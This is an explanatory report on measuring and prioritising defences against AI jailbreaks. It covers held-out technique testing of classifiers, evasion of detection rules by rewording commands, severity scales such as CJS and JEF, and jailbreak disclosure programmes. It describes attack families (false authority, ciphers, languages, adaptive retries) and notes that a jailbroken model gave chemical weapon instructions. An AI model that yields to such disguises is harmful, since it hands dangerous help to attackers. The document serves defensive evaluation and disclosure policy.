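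*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,251 rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, three commercial products that watch a company's computers for signs of intrusion. The vendors label each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it should detect. Each product had at least one rule for between 48% and 55% of the 191 techniques in ATT&CK at the time. When the researchers counted only the rules that vendors rated as high risk, which analysts are likely to look at first, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black doesn't publish risk ratings.

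None of the products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, often for good reason. The researchers judged that 21 of the 53 had no effective detection method, and 13 targeted systems other than the computers these products monitor. A vendor could reach 100% coverage only by adding rules that rarely work or constantly raise false alarms.

A technique counts as covered if it has at least one rule. In each product, about 10% to 13% of techniques had exactly one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for its most heavily covered technique.

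The labels were also inconsistent. The researchers found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that at least two products had rules for. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique label. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a Windows program that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic labelled the behaviour as a way to control a hacked machine and Splunk labelled it as a way to smuggle data out. Both labels are reasonable, but a customer comparing coverage charts would see a difference between two products that detect the same thing. A risk-assessment company told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

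### Rules that recognise one spelling

A rule can also miss most versions of the technique it is meant to detect. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) tested 292 public detection rules that look for suspicious commands on Windows. They carried out the behaviour each rule describes, checked that the rule raised an alert, and then tried to rewrite the command so that it did exactly the same thing without raising one. They used five kinds of change: adding characters the computer ignores, swapping in synonyms, leaving out unnecessary parts, reordering the command, and writing a value in another form.

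They fully evaded 110 rules and partly evaded another 19, together 44% of the rules. They suspected that 51 more could be evaded but couldn't confirm it. Twelve rules were faulty and failed to detect even what they were written to detect.

The researchers didn't need a new technique or even a different program for any of this. Many of the rules recognised only some spellings of one procedure. *Summiting the Pyramid* would give such rules a low score, but a coverage chart would show the technique as covered. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) describes software that automatically finds different programs with the same effect.

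Uetz and colleagues also built a detector for these evasions. They trained it on the rules and on a company's normal activity, so it could measure which of the two a new command resembled more. In four weeks of data from a network with more than 50,000 users, it caught 70% of their 512 evasions without a false alert. That is encouraging, but the researchers had designed the evasions to beat the rules, not the new detector. People can also reword a jailbreak much more freely than a Windows command, which the computer must still be able to read.

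### Holding out whole techniques

An AI developer can make the same mistake with a classifier. A common way to test one is to collect attacks, shuffle them, train on most and test on the rest. Suppose the shoe shop's engineers have 200 versions of a message whose sender falsely claims to work there. A random split with 80% for training puts about 160 of them in the training set and 40 in the test set. The test then mostly measures whether the classifier recognises close variants of messages it was trained on.

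To find out more, the engineers can remove the whole technique from training, including every combination that uses it, and then test on it. Kirch and colleagues did this with their probes, and Anthropic tested its classifiers on disguises that it had left out of the training variations. A fuller protocol would have five steps:

1. Train without the technique and test on it. This estimates how the defence would handle a technique that nobody has reported yet.
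2. Put the technique back into training and test on new variants from another team or another model. Variants from a single source tend to share habits that a classifier can learn.
3. Combine the technique with other techniques, encodings and languages.
4. Give attackers a fixed number of tries and let them change their approach after each refusal.
5. Test honest requests that have the same form as the attack.

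Suppose the engineers have 1,000 attacks, 200 for each of five techniques, and concentrate on false authority. Their results might look like this.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Random split of all the attacks | 190 of 200 caught (95%) |
| False authority held out of training | 80 of 200 caught (40%) |
| False authority back in training, new variants from an outside team | 150 of 200 caught (75%) |
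| The same variants combined with a story, a cipher or another language | 110 of 200 caught (55%) |
| Attackers with 20 tries each | 15 of 50 attackers stopped (30%) |
| Ordinary customers' messages | 10 of 1,000 blocked (1%) |
| Honest messages that mention a job at the shop | 60 of 300 blocked (20%) |

The 95% is accurate for attacks that closely resemble the collection. But if the engineers reported only that figure, their manager would probably expect the classifier to handle the next new technique too, and the 40% shows that it may not. For false authority, the best estimate is 75% against people who don't react to a refusal and 30% against those who do.

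The last row shows that the classifier has partly learned to react to any mention of a job. The test on ordinary customers misses this problem because few of them work at the shop. Lowering the threshold to catch more impostors would block even more real employees, so a staff login may be a better fix than more training.

Public tests have started to count both kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. A single score is useful for comparing models, but a developer looking for gaps needs separate results for each technique and for honest requests that resemble it.

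### What can spoil the test

The 200 attacks in the held-out test are all examples of one technique. If the engineers hold out each of their five techniques in turn, they might catch 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 90%, an average of 68%. Thousands of extra variants would make each figure more precise but would barely help predict the catch rate for a sixth technique, which could easily fall outside the range. The engineers should also pay more attention to the 40% than to the average, because attackers can choose the technique that works best.

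The result depends on how the engineers divide attacks into techniques. If they list "fake manager" and "fake auditor" as separate techniques and hold out only one, a nearly identical technique stays in the training set, and the score goes up although the defence is no better. Given how often security vendors label the same behaviour differently, two developers could easily publish held-out scores that aren't comparable. They would at least need to publish their definitions with the scores.

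No technique is completely new to a classifier built on a language model that was trained on papers and forum posts about jailbreaks. Test items can also leak into later training data, so Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private. Gray Swan collects the attacks from public red-teaming competitions, so the collection can keep growing. Old attacks belong in the collection too, because a model's successor may still be vulnerable to them, as *Security Stress Test* found with DeepSeek.

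The first step of the protocol also requires many training runs, since the developer has to retrain the defence once for every technique it holds out. With FAR.AI's 67 primitives, that would be 67 runs. A developer could start with broad families, such as the seven from the Rome challenge, and then split up the families with the worst results.

### Which gap should a developer fix first?

How urgently a technique needs work depends on how many attacks get through and how much damage each one does, so a low detection rate isn't necessarily urgent. Suppose the shop's bot receives 400 false claims of authority a month and misses 25% of them, so 100 get through. It also receives 10 ciphers and misses 60%, so 6 get through. The engineers should work on false authority first unless a successful cipher does at least 17 times as much damage as a successful false claim. That is unlikely for a shoe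 shop, but a company that worries about biological weapons might well work on ciphers first.

These counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed. They will also change after the fix, because some of the people who used to claim they were managers will try a cipher instead, so the engineers have to count again. They should also consider how many honest users a fix would block and how much effort each gap takes to exploit, which FAR.AI tried to capture with its price per jailbreak.

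In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10, and for years the US government based its repair deadlines on that score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, because severity doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, an organisation using EPSS can achieve the same reduction in risk with an eighth of the repair work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need data on real misuse, and developers hold most of that data.

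### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The jailbreak scales proposed so far mostly rate severity. Anthropic outlined one on June 30, 2026, when it announced the return of Fable 5 after the export controls. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on a more detailed draft three days later. Anthropic is developing the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes.

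| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

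The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the level but may raise it, for example if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix, becomes more dangerous together with another unfixed jailbreak, or produced one exceptionally harmful result, such as a previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

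A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. This is why the Log4Shell jailbreak in Anthropic's example would get CJS-0 today, even if it were public and worked on the first try.

This makes sense for deciding how quickly to respond today, but it makes the scale a poor measure of coverage. A technique that gets today's model to find only old flaws may get next year's model to find new ones. A developer that files the report as informational could then release a stronger model with the same gap. Developers should rescore their unfixed jailbreaks before each release.

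Discoverability can also change even if the model doesn't. A jailbreak known only to a trusted researcher scores zero on this axis, and it gets the full score once somebody posts it on a forum. That reflects the real danger, but it means a low level may last only until the jailbreak becomes public.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system whose criteria include capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, similar to the first three axes of Anthropic's scale.

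CJS scores a single finding, meaning one particular way of jailbreaking a model, against the tools available at the time. Its breadth axis measures how many tasks the technique unlocks, but not how many variants would work or whether other companies' models are vulnerable. The same false claim of permission could get CJS-1 in a report where it unlocked a simple scan and CJS-3 in one where it unlocked an advanced exploit, so the scale can't give false authority one permanent score. The Forum's criteria also seem to suit single findings.

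### Scoring a tactic across models

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* comes closer to scoring a technique. It tests a jailbreak tactic on models from several vendors and on several forbidden subjects, then calculates a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD).

BV is the share of vendors whose models the tactic works on, and BM is the share of individual models it works on. RT (retargetability) is the share of subjects the tactic works on, or zero if an attacker can't adapt it to other subjects. FD (fidelity) is the average quality of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

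In 0DIN's example, a tactic gets a score of 6.95:

| Part of the score | Result | Most points possible | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 3 of 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Models | 7 of 10 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Subjects | 2 of 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Quality of the answers | 80% | 3 | 2.4 |
| Total | | 10 | 6.95 |

The formula has no term for how much harm the answers could do, which can produce odd rankings. 0DIN's standard subjects include chemical and biological weapons but also the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel, which models shouldn't reproduce for copyright reasons. A tactic that gets a perfect copy of the chapter from every model but works on nothing else would score 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.3) = 7.0. A tactic that gets perfect instructions for a weapon, but only from one model out of ten and one vendor out of five, would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3) = 3.65, even though a developer would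 want to fix it first.

JEF also depends on the prompts the researcher tried. If a badly worded story fails on one vendor's model, the score drops, even though a better story might have worked. To score the technique itself, testers would have to try many variants on each model and use the best result for each.

Severity scores and coverage tests work best together. Suppose a developer patches a CJS-3 jailbreak and blocks 99 of 100 new variants. If the remaining variant unlocks the same help just as easily, an attacker who finds it still has a CJS-3 jailbreak. The developer can therefore report both the share of variants the patch blocks and the severity of the worst one that still works.

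### What is wrong with jailbreak reporting?

Developers can score and fix only the jailbreaks they know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that outside researchers often have no safe way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and has reported jailbreaks himself.

They first complain that many companies have no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Google lets users flag a bad answer within its products but not describe the method that produced it, so the company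 receives a known bad output and has to guess the technique.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be allowed to warn the competitor. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit without such an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

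The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A company that has advertised its model's resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to call a new one minor. Resilient Cyber has a similar worry about CJS and would prefer that an industry body maintain the scale, not the companies it applies to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS but want a way to appeal to an independent expert. They add that companies may be reluctant even to acknowledge a report, since a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

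Google defends its policy differently, arguing that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because jailbreaks take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiments support this, but only for familiar techniques and attackers who don't adapt. Even if a lasting fix takes as long as Google says, it would still benefit from knowing which techniques work on its models.

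Both critics have an interest in better treatment for people who find jailbreaks, and Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers. But readers can easily check their description of the channels against the companies' published rules. They would find it much harder to establish how often companies play down a serious report, because the agreements keep the reports secret.

### What would developers have to share?

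A jailbreak technique that works on one company's model may work on others, so companies could learn from each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

A collection of old attacks is the simplest thing to share. 0DIN packages known attacks from its bounty programme as automatic tests for two open-source tools, Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, and its own scanner runs more than 450 such tests. These tests are useful for checking that a fixed vulnerability hasn't returned. But once developers train on them, a good result is no better evidence of coverage than a good result on a random train/test split.

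To help another company cover the technique, a developer would have to send more than the prompt, because the exact text may fail on a different model even if the technique works there. The recipient needs an entry like the one the shop wrote for false authority, enough variants to train on, and a set of similar honest requests. Some of these would come from real users' conversations, so the sender would have to remove personal details or write new examples.

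The companies would also have to label techniques in the same way, which the security vendors often failed to do even with a shared taxonomy. If their labels differ, a company may mistake a familiar technique for a new one, or wrongly assume its tests already cover a new one.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and publish statistics on how long fixes take. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Under this model, researchers keep a flaw secret for a limited time while companies fix it, and no single company can suppress it forever. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but the tool still depends on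 AI companies agreeing to take part.

A clearinghouse could also make the tests harder to game. It might send developers 80 variants of a new technique and keep another 20 secret, then run those 20 against each developer's fix and report the score. It would need the developers' permission to test their models without losing its accounts. It would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal.
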